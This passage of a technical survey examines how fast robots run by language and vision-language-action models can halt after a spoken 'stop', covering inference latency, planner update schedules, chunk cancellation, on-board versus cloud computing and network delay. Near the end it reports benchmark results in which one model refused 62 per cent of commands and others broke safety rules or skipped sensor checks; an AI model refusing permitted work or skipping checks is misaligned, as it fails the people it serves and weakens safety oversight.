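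The slowest result came from an earlier run of Claude with the full history and no caching. The median time per command was 48.3 seconds, rising from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it. Prefill alone is unlikely to take that long in a data centre. Longer prompts also use up a customer's token allowance faster, and the software was set to wait up to a minute before retrying a refused request. Much of the 48 seconds may therefore have been spent waiting to retry, which delays a spoken stop as much as slow inference of the same length would.

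### Newer models and speech models

The benchmark's models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and whole turns are the wrong measure for a stop. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) times the individual stages instead. The researchers played recordings of a truck operator to three voice systems that negotiated freight prices, with 77 calls for each system. Two of the systems chained a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. In both, the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, took a median of about 0.68 seconds to start its output when it didn't call a function. GPT-4.1 mini is no longer new either, but this figure is much closer to the time to first token than the 4 to 6 seconds for a whole turn.

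Responses with a function call took about a second longer in all three systems. A robot may avoid much of that delay because it can halt as soon as the call arrives, whereas a voice agent often has to wait for the function's result and then produce a reply based on it.

Speech models that work without a separate recogniser take around a second to produce sound. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 0.96 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its lowest reasoning setting, 1.14 for GPT-Realtime-2 at its high setting and 1.54 for Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus. The figure for GPT-Realtime-2 is about half the 2.33 seconds that *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports for high effort. The amount of reasoning depends on the question, so the questions in the two tests may have required different amounts.

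The third system in Popoca Moran and colleagues' test was GPT-Live, OpenAI's newest speech model, which is full-duplex. OpenAI advertises a delay of 0.8 seconds, but the listener in the test waited a median of 2.44 seconds for a proper answer, and 4.81 seconds at the 95th percentile. These figures can both be right because they measure different things. GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds according to the timestamps it attaches to its words, but these mark positions in the recording and leave out the time that sound spends in transit and in OpenAI's servers. Transit and server time added another 1.37 seconds and hardly varied. Little of this was network delay, since the round trip to open a connection to OpenAI took about 42 milliseconds.

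Popoca Moran and colleagues also tried GPT-Live with one-line instructions and no functions. According to its timestamps, it began to answer at about the moment the speaker finished, but the first sound arrived more than 1.2 seconds later, a delay that a faster decision by the model could not have shortened.

GPT-Live leaves function calls to a second model, which OpenAI says runs separately while the conversation continues. In the freight test, that model was GPT-4.1 mini again, and responses that involved it took a median of 3.07 seconds, compared with 2.15 for the rest. A robot with this setup might say "okay, stopping" before the second model has called the stop function.

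## How often does the robot's planner take in a new instruction?

A robot can keep moving after the language model has produced the halt token. If the motion planner is a VLA model that receives "stop" like any other instruction, it reads the word only when it starts its next inference call.

A "stop" that arrives just after a call has started can't affect the action chunk that call produces. It can take effect only after the next call has started and finished. In this layout, the halt order is the first command of a chunk that tells the robot to stay where it is.

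The planner update period is the time between two readings. It depends on how long a call takes, how many movements the robot carries out from each chunk (the execution horizon), and when the software starts the next call.

### Three ways to schedule the calls

VLALagBench, by Wen and colleagues, studies how slow inference affects robot arms that handle moving objects. In the main tests, three VLA models controlled a simulated arm at 20 movements per second, so one control step lasted 50 milliseconds. The usual execution horizon was five movements. The paper compares three execution modes, which differ in when the next model call starts and what the robot does in the meantime.

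In synchronous execution, the software requests a new chunk only after the arm has finished its five movements. The arm holds its position and grip until the chunk arrives. If a call takes 100 milliseconds, the arm alternates between moving for 250 milliseconds and pausing for 100.

Lazy asynchronous execution removes the pause. The software starts the next call while the arm still has movements left, just early enough for the new chunk to arrive as the fifth movement ends. The first movements in the new chunk were meant for moments that have already passed, so the arm skips them.

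In continuous asynchronous execution, the software starts a new call as soon as the previous one finishes, and the arm switches to each new chunk when it arrives. If each call takes 100 milliseconds, the arm carries out only two movements from each chunk.

Developers have good reasons to avoid the pauses. In one simulated task, an arm controlled by π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, had to drop a package into a moving basket. With 200-millisecond calls, pausing slowed the arm's approach by 34 per cent. When the basket moved at 10 centimetres per second, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised the success rate from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent. Continuous execution can help further when placement has to be precise, but it needs more computing. With 100-millisecond calls, it makes ten calls per second, compared with four for lazy execution and about three for synchronous.

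### How long an instruction waits

Wen and colleagues measured success at tasks and didn't test spoken stops. They don't calculate the delay for a new instruction either, but it follows from the three schedules. Let L be the duration of a call and H the execution horizon, both in control steps. An instruction that arrives just before a reading waits only for the call itself, which takes L. An instruction that arrives just after a reading waits a whole update period longer. So

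longest delay = update period + L

average delay = half the update period + L

The average assumes that the instruction is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle. That seems reasonable for short cycles. Speech recognition and the language model may already have added a second or more of delay, so the moment the person spoke has little to do with where the robot is in a 350-millisecond cycle when the instruction arrives.

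The table gives the formulas for each mode, and the delays for L = 2 and H = 5 with 50-millisecond steps.

| Mode | Update period | Average delay | Longest delay | Example: average (ms) | Example: longest (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | H + L | L + (H + L)/2 | 2L + H | 275 | 450 |
| Lazy | H | L + H/2 | L + H | 225 | 350 |
| Continuous | L | 1.5L | 2L | 150 | 200 |

*EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range, from L to L + H, for the time an asynchronous robot takes to respond to a change in its surroundings. The model receives instructions together with the camera images, so the same range should apply to a new instruction.

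The formulas also assume that every call takes the same time and that the model halts the robot at once when given "stop". The second assumption is more doubtful, because VLA models learn from recordings of tasks labelled with instructions such as "pick up the cup". If few recordings show a robot stopping on command, the model may process "stop" promptly and still keep the robot moving.

Synchronous execution has the longest delay, but the robot stands still for part of it. After the instruction arrives, the robot carries out at most H old movements, which take 250 milliseconds in the example, compared with a maximum of 350 in lazy mode and 200 in continuous mode. On average, the robot makes about 160 milliseconds of old movement in synchronous mode, 150 in continuous mode and 225 in lazy mode. Lazy execution is therefore the worst of the three at limiting how far the robot travels after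 "stop", even though it is better than synchronous execution at catching a moving basket.

VLALagBench measures delay with observation staleness, the average age of the camera image behind each movement. In the example, this is 200 milliseconds for both synchronous and lazy execution. It can't substitute for the instruction delay because it covers only the moments when the robot is moving, and a person can also say "stop" during a pause.

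### Long chunks and slow computers

Five movements is a short horizon. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, tested a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a horizon of 25. At 20 movements per second, the arm moved for 1.25 seconds and then waited for the next chunk. The task was to pick up a cup and drop it into a basket. The researchers ran SmolVLA, a small VLA model, on four different computers, and the time from requesting a chunk to receiving it ranged from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds. The synchronous formulas then give these delays for an instruction:

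| Computer | Time to receive a chunk (seconds) | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop with an RTX 5070 graphics card | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.47 |
| Mac Mini M4 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 2.41 |
| Intel i9 processor | 2.16 | 3.87 | 5.58 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 processor | 3.65 | 6.10 | 8.56 |

On any of the four, the arm may continue its old movement for up to 1.25 seconds after "stop" reaches the planner. A faster computer can't reduce that maximum. On the laptop, most of the delay comes from the length of the chunk, so a better graphics card would hardly help.

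The slow computers create another danger. With the slowest one, the arm spent 73 per cent of its time standing still, waiting for a chunk. Someone who says "stop" during one of these waits sees a motionless arm and may think the command has worked. But the next chunk is still based on the old instruction. The arm can start moving up to 3.7 seconds later and continue for 1.25 seconds, by which time the person may have reached in to take the cup.

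Ordinary tests of task success don't reveal any of this. The arm completed the task 15 times out of 20 with the fastest computer and 14 times with the slowest. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added artificial delays of up to two seconds to ALOHA, a different robot, and it still succeeded in at least nine in ten attempts. Nothing in these scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so waiting did no harm. When Wen and colleagues had π0.5 set a bowl down on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent. A person who says "stop" has often just seen something change, so the moving-plate test is probably the better guide to how delay affects a spoken stop.

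Carrying out fewer movements from each chunk is the simplest way to shorten the wait, but it can make the robot do the task less well. Nguyen and colleagues varied the horizon for SmolVLA in simulation, with the model running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer. The delays below again come from the synchronous formula and assume 20 movements per second.

| Movements carried out per chunk | Task success | Longest delay (seconds) |
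| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 98% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 38% | 3.4 |

A developer who tuned this robot for task success alone would choose 16 movements per chunk and accept twice the delay of the shortest setting. This is understandable, because with one movement per chunk the robot would move for 50 milliseconds and then wait about 360 milliseconds for the next chunk, so every task would take several times as long. The longest setting does badly on both task success and delay.

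Calls to larger models take longer. Yang and colleagues measured about 1.4 seconds per call for π0.5 on a Jetson Orin with PyTorch, the software most researchers use. Even in continuous mode, an instruction could wait up to 2.8 seconds. If the operator lowers the computer's power limit from 50 to 30 watts to save the battery, each call takes 2.3 seconds and the longest wait rises to 4.6 seconds. With software that Yang's team wrote for this kind of computer, a call took 271 milliseconds, which would cut the longest wait to about half a second.

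A robot can keep moving during calls this long only if its chunks are long enough. Each chunk has to cover the H movements the robot is due to carry out plus the L movements it needs while the next call runs. The ten-movement chunks of two of the models in VLALagBench reach that limit when a call takes 250 milliseconds. With slower calls, the robot runs out of movements and pauses. The pauses make it clumsier at its task, but they also limit how many old movements it can make after a "stop".

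Published call times are only a rough guide to how long a call will take on a particular robot. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 246 milliseconds for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor. Yang and colleagues measured 448 milliseconds for the same model on the same type of computer. In continuous mode, the longest wait would be 0.5 seconds by the first measurement and 0.9 seconds by the second. π0 produces a chunk by refining random numbers in several steps, and Zhou and colleagues used only four, which may explain part of the difference.

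### Slow planners above fast controllers

Many robots use a large model to understand language and a small one to move the body. The large model's rate matters more for a spoken stop, because that model has to interpret the words. The small model runs much more often, and its rate is usually the more impressive number in a company's announcement.

Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes the company's humanoid control system, which uses two models. System 2, with 7 billion parameters, takes in camera images and spoken or written commands seven to nine times per second. It condenses what the robot should do into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and stores it in shared memory. System 1, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest vector and the camera images to command the upper body 200 times per second.

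System 1 receives a vector from System 2, not the spoken words. It runs at 200 Hz, or once every 5 milliseconds, but gets a new vector at most nine times per second. It therefore uses each vector 22 to 29 times and keeps acting on the old goal until System 2 sends a new vector. If System 2 starts each pass as soon as the last one ends, the continuous formula applies, and a "stop" can wait between 220 and 290 milliseconds.

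System 1 receives new camera images at its full rate, so it could respond to a hand in its path much sooner than to a word, provided its training covered such cases. The robot's response to language also depends on its training labels. Figure used another model to infer, from clips of the robot, what instruction would have produced the movement. "Stop" could become a label only if the clips included a robot stopping.

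Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a new third layer, System 0, which keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times per second. The announcement again gives 200 Hz for System 1 but no rate for System 2, which still handles language, so the published rates are little help in estimating how quickly Helix 02 could respond to a spoken stop. The original Helix's rate may not apply to the newest version, Helix 2.5, either. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on data about human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model.

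NVIDIA's GR00T models take in the instruction at every call, so their call rate is more informative. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a VLA model for humanoid robots, for early access in April. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports cutting the time per call on a Jetson Thor from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds, or 25 calls per second. If the robot actually makes 25 calls per second, a new instruction waits at most 80 milliseconds. But each call produces a chunk of movements, and a developer may let the robot carry out much more of it before the next call. Nguyen and colleagues had the same model carry out 16 movements per chunk in simulation. At 20 movements per second in lazy mode, the robot would make one call every 0.8 seconds, and an instruction could wait 0.84 seconds, about ten times as long, with no change in the computer's speed.

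When a planner passes written commands to a VLA model, the delays of the two models add up. Hi Robot's planner runs once a second and also whenever the user speaks. If it ran only on the one-second schedule, a "stop" could wait up to a second before the planner began processing it. Even when speech triggers the planner immediately, the planner must finish its inference, and the new command then waits until the VLA model next reads its input.

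Some methods for making robots more responsive can make them slower to respond to speech. Yang and colleagues report a reaction time of 97 milliseconds for π0.5 on the Jetson Orin, although a full call takes 271 milliseconds. π0.5 has a vision-language part, which processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller part called the action expert, which turns the result into movements. To save time, EagleVLA often skips the vision-language part and uses a small added module to predict its output. The robot then gets new movements about ten times per second, but a changed instruction can't affect them until the vision-language part runs again.

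According to Yang and colleagues, the vision-language part runs again when the module's confidence in its predictions falls below a threshold. In their example, this happens mainly when the robot grasps or places an object. If a person said "stop" while the robot was carrying a bowl across the table, the word might have no effect until the robot began to put the bowl down. Developers could fix this by running the vision-language part whenever the instruction changes. The relevant delay would then be the 271 milliseconds of a full call plus any time left in the call in progress, not the 97 milliseconds.

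### Finishing the step or cancelling it

A planner can also be slow by design, because it accepts a new instruction only after finishing what it is doing. A robot that worked this way could take a very long time to stop. Liu and colleagues criticize several earlier systems for this, including Hi Robot. They say its planner applies a new instruction only after the robot has completed the current small step, such as picking up an item. But Hi Robot's planner runs again immediately when the user speaks, so the criticism may not be fair.

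In the UR10e test, the arm needed an average of about 335 movements to grasp the cup when using the fastest computer. At 17.7 movements per second, including waits, "pick up the cup" took about 19 seconds. With the slowest computer, the same step took about 70 seconds. Other robots are quicker. Figure says Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute demonstration with 61 separate actions, or about four seconds per action. Even four seconds is many times longer than the delay from Helix's 7-to-9 Hz language model.

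A robot has much less reason to finish its current step when told to "stop" than when given another task. A robot that abandons a grasp halfway to start a new task may drop a glass, but one told to stop can usually hold its arm still and keep its grip, as the synchronous arms in VLALagBench do during every pause.

Reading the instruction more often would also help. Liu and colleagues mention Switch-VLA, which uses the latest command each time it generates movements. They argue that this limits the model's size, because a large model would be too slow to run that often. So the model best at interpreting "whoa, not there" may be too big for this approach.

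A better way to handle "stop" is to bypass the VLA model and cancel the chunk directly. A program between the model and the motors stores the remaining movements and sends them out one at a time. In vla.cpp, this program is separate from the server that runs the model. If such a program receives the halt token directly, it can delete the remaining movements before the next control step. At 20 movements per second, that takes at most 50 milliseconds, regardless of the chunk's length or the model's speed. For the UR10e, the longest wait at this stage would fall from between 1.5 and 8.6 seconds to 50 milliseconds. VITA-E's halt token similarly breaks the loop that generates movements.

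Deleting the stored movements isn't enough if a call is already running. The call will return a chunk based on the old instruction, and if the program accepts that chunk, the robot will start moving again. On the slowest of the four computers, this could happen more than three seconds after the robot had stopped. The program therefore has to discard any chunk that the model started before the halt. It also has to stop requesting new chunks, because a VLA model that still has "pick up the cup" as its instruction will resume the task.

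The software also has to replace the deleted movements with another command. For an arm bolted to a table, a command to hold its position is usually enough. A walking humanoid would fall over if the software cut off every command, so the software that keeps it balanced has to keep running. In Helix 02, a cancellation could replace the targets from System 1 with a stable standing pose and leave System 0 running.

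Cancelling also avoids a side effect of the methods that make asynchronous robots move smoothly. Real-time chunking, for example, does not change the movements that the robot will make during a call, and fits the rest of the new chunk to them to prevent jerks when the robot switches chunks. But if the new chunk is meant to stop the robot, fitting it to the old movement may make the robot slow down gradually instead of stopping as soon as it could.

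The software still has to distinguish a stop from a change of task, because the two can lead to opposite behaviour. When a user gives VITA-E a different task, it interrupts the old one, then returns the robot to its initial pose by playing the stored movements in reverse, which is meant to make the switch safe. But if someone shouts "no, not that one!" because a hand is in the way, and the model interprets this as a request for another object, the robot will stop and then move back along the path it came by.

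## What changes when the model runs on the robot instead of in the cloud?

Deleting the stored movements removes the planner's share of the delay, but the language model still has to produce the halt token first. How long that takes depends partly on where the model runs. A data centre can run a larger model, and run it faster, but the request and the answer have to cross a network. A model on the robot needs no network, but the robot's battery and cooling limit how much computing it can do. An edge server near the robot, for instance in the same factory, is a compromise because it can use a powerful chip and messages to it travel only a short distance.

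For the same model, the server answers sooner if

network delay < computing time on the robot − computing time on the server

### A calculated comparison

Jiang and colleagues estimated both sides of this inequality with VLA-Perf, their tool for calculating the speed of VLA models. It estimates computing time from the chip's arithmetic and memory limits. For each message, it adds a fixed network delay plus the message's size divided by the connection's bandwidth.

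They applied it to π0, a VLA model with 2.7 billion parameters, using images from three cameras. The servers in the table have a B100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The last column is the total minus the B100's computing time of about 3 milliseconds.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Total delay (ms) | Network share (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 53 | 0 |
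| Edge server | WiFi 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Edge server | 5G | 28 | 25 |
| Edge server | 4G | 73 | 70 |
| Nearby cloud | Wired | 23 | 20 |
| Distant cloud | 4G | 273 | 270 |

The Thor on the robot takes about 49 milliseconds longer than the B100 server to compute a chunk, so the server is faster only if the network adds less than that. 5G adds half that difference, and 4G adds more than all of it. For the distant cloud, 250 of the 273 milliseconds are fixed delay, and most of the rest is spent uploading the camera images. Sending only a short written instruction would save most of the other 23 milliseconds but would not reduce the fixed delay.

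Jiang and colleagues conclude that a server is usually faster than the robot's own computer, even if the server has only a consumer graphics card. The exceptions are slow mobile connections and distant data centres. Still, all six delays are short compared with the 500 milliseconds of silence that OpenAI's speech detector waits for by default.

The server's speed advantage grows with model size. With a hypothetical 9-billion-parameter version of π0, the robot's Thor would need about 256 milliseconds per call and the server's B100 about 14. Including network delay, the distant cloud over 4G would be only about 30 milliseconds slower than the robot at that size, and with 17 billion parameters it would be about 180 milliseconds faster.

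The same comparison works for a language model that calls a stop function. The worked example in the section on inference used a model with 8 billion one-byte parameters and a 4,000-token prompt. The B100's memory is about 30 times as fast as the Thor's, and its rated speed is 3,500 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. That gives these computing times, without any network delay:

| Position of the halt token | Jetson Thor (seconds) | B100 (seconds) |
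| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 20th | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| After 300 reasoning tokens | 9 | 0.3 |

The Thor's times are based on a measured arithmetic speed and the B100's on a rated one, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. If the model outputs the halt token first, a network delay of about 0.2 seconds is enough to make the server no faster than the robot. If the model reasons first, the delay would have to be almost nine seconds. Running the model on the robot instead of the server therefore adds much less time when the halt token comes first.

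VLA-Perf assumes that every message over 5G takes 10 milliseconds plus the time to transfer its contents. It also assumes that no message is lost or waits behind another customer's request, and that a single robot has the whole B100 to itself. The method therefore produces one delay for each set-up and can't estimate a p95 or p99. Delays on real connections vary. *FogROS2-PLR* (2024) includes a proof that one server on one ordinary connection can't reliably meet a deadline, although this follows almost directly from its assumption that such connections are sometimes late.

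VLA-Perf also assumes nearly perfect software. It calculates that π0 takes 53 milliseconds on the Thor and 31 on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Zhou and colleagues measured 246 and 102 milliseconds, which makes the RTX 4090 faster by 144 milliseconds instead of 22. More realistic software would therefore favour the server even more, although a more realistic network would favour the robot.

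Jiang and colleagues leave out camera and motor delays. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports a delay of about 50 milliseconds before a camera image reaches the software, and another 15 milliseconds between a command and the robot's movement. These delays are the same wherever the model runs. The camera delay affects a spoken stop only if the model needs to see the scene to interpret the command.

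### Measured times on robot computers

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLA models on two small computers suitable for robots, the Jetson Thor and one with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ processor. Each model received the same camera images and instruction from LIBERO, the simulated environment in which ELLSA was tested. Depending on the model, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds on the Thor, and between 114 milliseconds and 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer.

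The number of parameters explained at most 15 per cent of this variation. The slowest model, VLA-0, has 3.8 billion parameters and GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion, yet VLA-0 took 53 times as long on the Thor. VLA-0 generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another, while GR00T N1.7 refines a whole chunk of movements in a few steps. DeepThinkVLA, which reasons before it moves, took 2.4 seconds per call on the Thor and 0.14 seconds with its reasoning turned off. Xu and colleagues caution that how well it performs tasks with reasoning turned off needs to be tested separately.

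A robot that passes "stop" to its VLA model as an ordinary instruction has to wait for at least one of these calls. For such a robot, the choice of model can matter far more than whether it runs on the robot or on a server. VLA-0 would add more than six seconds to every spoken stop even without a network.

Better software can also make calls much faster. Xu and colleagues cut a π0.5 call on the Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds and a GR00T N1.7 call from 119 to 46. Their π0.5 time is below VLA-Perf's 53 milliseconds for the similar π0, though their faster version stores much of the model in fewer bits and processes fewer images. The fastest software supports only these two of the 18 models, and only on the Thor.

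Speeding up a model can also change what it does. When Xu and colleagues ran two compiled copies of π0.5 on the same images, the copies sometimes gave opposite commands to the gripper. It would be sensible to retest a robot's response to "stop" after every speedup, because developers' usual tests measure success at tasks.

### Why on-board timing varies

A robot can still get slow answers without a network, although Xu and colleagues found little variation between repeated measurements in most configurations. In 18 of the 19 they ran on the Thor, the p95 was no more than about 10 per cent above the median. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, with a median of 250 milliseconds and a p95 of 360. But the test conditions were more favourable than those on a working robot. Each model ran alone, on the same images every time, for at most 100 timed calls, and most tests lasted no longer than a minute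 and a half.

The amount of computation can depend on the scene. Xu and colleagues also ran the models on 24 different images from one task. The typical inference time varied from image to image by 2 per cent for π0.5, but by 122 per cent for a version of MolmoAct2 that generates its movements token by token, because some scenes needed many more tokens than others. Inference time also varies for a language model that generates a sentence before its halt token, because the length of the sentence varies.

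On the robot, the language model shares processors with other programs. Suppose it shares a graphics processor with the VLA model π0.5, and the processor finishes one job before starting the next. With the standard software, a π0.5 call takes 405 milliseconds on the Thor, so a stop request that arrives during a call waits 200 milliseconds on average and 405 at most. If the processor works on both jobs at once, both slow down. Faster software for the VLA model can therefore shorten the response to a spoken stop, even if that model never processes the word "stop".

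The CPU can also cause delays. It prepares the images and text before the GPU begins, and in the fastest version of GR00T N1.7 this preparation took 39 per cent of the call's total time. About a third of that was spent waking CPU cores that had gone idle while the GPU was busy. Using a single core would avoid this delay. On a robot, the CPU may also have to handle balance, navigation and speech recognition, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the effect of this extra work.

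Heat can also slow inference, because a chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed and a robot has little room for cooling. The effect is probably similar to that of a lower power limit, which made π0.5 calls about 60 per cent longer in Yang and colleagues' tests. A 90-second test would not detect a slowdown that appears only after an hour of lifting boxes.

Calls also take longer as the model's context grows. π0 normally uses only the current camera images, but Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect of keeping earlier ones too. A call on the Thor would take 53 milliseconds with only the current images, 123 milliseconds with 100 sets of images, and 768 milliseconds with 1,000 sets. At ten sets per second, the robot would collect 1,000 sets in less than two minutes. The B100 would slow down by a larger factor, but a call with 1,000 sets would still take only 85 milliseconds. A growing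 conversation has a similar effect on a language model, though text usually takes up fewer tokens than images.

Developers have more control over delays on the robot than over delays on a public network. They can limit the model's context, reserve a processor for stop requests and test the robot when it is hot. These measures make slow answers rarer but don't by themselves guarantee a maximum delay.

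### Dividing the model between robot and server

Some robots split a VLA model between a server and their onboard computer. The large part, which interprets the images and the instruction, runs on the server, and a small part on the robot produces the movements. Jiang and colleagues calculated that this works badly for π0 because the robot has to download the large part's intermediate results. The download takes about 258 milliseconds over 5G, almost five times as long as running the whole model on the Thor.

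Google split its first Gemini Robotics model between the cloud and the robot. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), engineers cut the cloud part's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The two parts together took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a chunk of movements. The robot made 50 movements per second, but a new instruction would still have taken about a quarter of a second to have any effect.

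*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudEdgeVLA, a system in which the robot doesn't wait for the server. A 7-billion-parameter model on the server produces a set of numbers that represents what the robot should do. A small network on the robot combines the latest set with the current camera image to choose the movements. In training, the small network often received numbers based on an old image but still had to produce the right movement for the current one.

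This works well for ordinary tasks. In the LIBERO simulator, Peng and colleagues delayed the server's images by random amounts of up to 40 steps, or two seconds at the simulator's usual speed. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 64 to 78 per cent of attempts, depending on the group of tasks, while VLASH, another method for slow connections, reached at most 6 per cent. They also had a real arm put a toy bear into a box with an extra second of round-trip delay. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in eight of ten attempts when nothing else moved and seven of ten when the target moved, while VLASH failed every time.

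For a spoken stop, however, this tolerance of delay is a disadvantage. The instruction goes only to the model on the server, and it affects the small network only through the numbers the server sends back. With an extra second of round-trip delay, the arm would continue the old task smoothly for more than a second after someone said "stop". If the connection failed, the arm could keep following the last numbers it had received, whereas a robot that waits for the server would run out of movements and pause.

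Peng and colleagues accept that a robot needs timestamps on the server's numbers and a local fallback for long disconnections. The timestamps would let the robot reject numbers that are too old. But the age limit can't be very short, or the robot would lose the tolerance of delay that makes the design useful. With a two-second limit, the robot could keep moving for two seconds after losing its connection, even if the person told it to stop.

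### Google's newest models

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released three models for robots. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA model, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller one that runs on the robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks with people, plans tasks and directs a VLA model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives no latency figure for any of them. The 250-millisecond figure from 2025 is for an older model and may no longer apply.

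Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 has "sub-second latency", which could mean 0.2 seconds or 0.9. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 20 centimetres in the first case and 90 in the second. Their announcement also gives a figure of 0.96 seconds, but that is the model's average error in finding when something happens in a video, not its response time.

Parada presents On-Device 2 as a model for robots that have to work without a network. That keeps the robot moving when the connection is poor, but it doesn't necessarily help with a spoken stop. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists text, images and the robot's own position data as inputs, and movement as the only output. The model can't listen to speech or call a stop function, so the robot needs other software for both.

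Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts sound, and Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists a streaming version that can call functions, but developers reach the model through Google's online services. Google DeepMind recommends combining its vision-language-action (VLA) models with a reasoning model for safety questions that depend on meaning, along with low-level controllers and hardware safety functions. If a developer chose ER 2 as the reasoning model, a robot running its VLA model onboard would still need the network to interpret a spoken stop. If the connection dropped, the robot could keep working but no longer respond to "stop".

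Google has become more cautious in describing what the smaller model can do. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* for the first version reported that the model performed similarly to Google's main robot model in new situations and at following instructions. The 2026 card claims competitive results only for tasks like those in the training data, and lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses. An unusual way of saying "stop" might also cause trouble, though the card doesn't cover this.

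### How large a model does "stop" need?

Bajrami and colleagues provide the best evidence on reliability and speed together. The p95 latency of their local model, qwen3:8b, was 1.3 times its median, while the cloud models ranged from 1.4 times for Gemini to 3.0 for GPT-4o-mini. But with the full conversation history, the local model broke the safety rules far more often than any cloud model. Even with a trimmed history, it broke them 51 times in 500 commands, compared with 36 for GPT-4o-mini and once each for Claude and Gemini.

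The cloud times include waits imposed by the providers, so location doesn't explain all of the difference in timing. qwen3:8b also made close to 100 procedural errors per 100 commands. That count includes skipped sensor checks, and skipping checks saves time. The model ran on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, so it might be slower on a robot's own computer.

A larger local model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In simulation, qwen3:30b broke no rules, but mainly because it refused 62 per cent of all commands. Bajrami and colleagues also ran this model on a real Unitree G1 with local speech recognition and no cloud service. When they disconnected the camera, the robot correctly refused to move, but they tried this only once.

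None of this shows that small models misunderstand "stop". A model can fail to reduce the robot's speed to 30 per cent near a person and still recognise a request to halt. Deciding whether an utterance means "halt now" is much easier, with only two possible answers.

A small model would also be very fast. In NVIDIA's measurements, a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the Thor produced its first token after about 10 milliseconds with a short prompt. VLA-Perf uses a fixed round-trip delay of 20 milliseconds for 5G, so even a powerful server could not answer in less than 20 milliseconds over that connection. To respond as quickly as it did in NVIDIA's measurements, the small model would need its own short prompt, without the function descriptions and conversation history that the main model receives.

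A larger model is mainly useful for understanding indirect requests such as "not that one", and for recognising that "stop it, you're killing me" is probably a joke between two people in the room. It is acceptable for a small model to halt the robot for the joke. Missing an indirect request is worse, so it makes sense to send the same words to the larger model as well and halt if either model classifies them as a request to stop.

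It is still unclear how small the first model can be. ELLSA's test used only phrases from its training, and the ring in Ding and colleagues' study recognised only five commands. A simple word list might do almost as well on such tests. To find out whether a small language model is enough, researchers would have to test it on many phrases it hasn't seen, spoken by people who are actually alarmed.

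## Where do the slowest answers come from?

The comparison of on-board and cloud models above mostly assumed a fixed network delay and an otherwise idle server. On a real robot, network delay and server load change from one command to the next. In published measurements, a working network usually adds tens or hundreds of milliseconds to an answer, while a busy server can add many seconds. During a network outage, though, the answer doesn't arrive at all.

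### Radio contention and lost packets

Devices on the same Wi-Fi channel have to take turns. Before sending, a device checks whether the channel is free. If it isn't, the device waits until it is, then waits a further random time so that two devices don't start together. The more devices there are, the longer a message can wait. On a 5G network, the base station decides when each device sends, so devices compete much less.

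*TARMM* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured pings from phones to a nearby server in one university building, over the building's Wi-Fi 6 network and a 5G network with five radio units. Both networks were nearly empty. Most 5G round trips took 15 to 40 milliseconds, but a large share of the Wi-Fi ones took more than 200, which the paper attributes mainly to contention. That is very slow for an almost idle Wi-Fi network. Power saving may have contributed, because a phone that switches its radio off between messages receives the reply late.

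Wi-Fi devices also resend any packet that the other side doesn't acknowledge. In the simulations of *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (2025), the average delay rose and fell almost exactly with the average number of attempts, even though every packet got through. *Wi-Fi Rate Adaptation for Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (2025), also a simulation study, found that far from the access point, faster-moving devices had longer delays. One reason is that a device chooses its transmission speed using the results of recent transmissions, which go out of date as it moves. Delays also grew when the simulation included a "hidden" interferer, a device that the sender can't detect and therefore transmits at the same time as.

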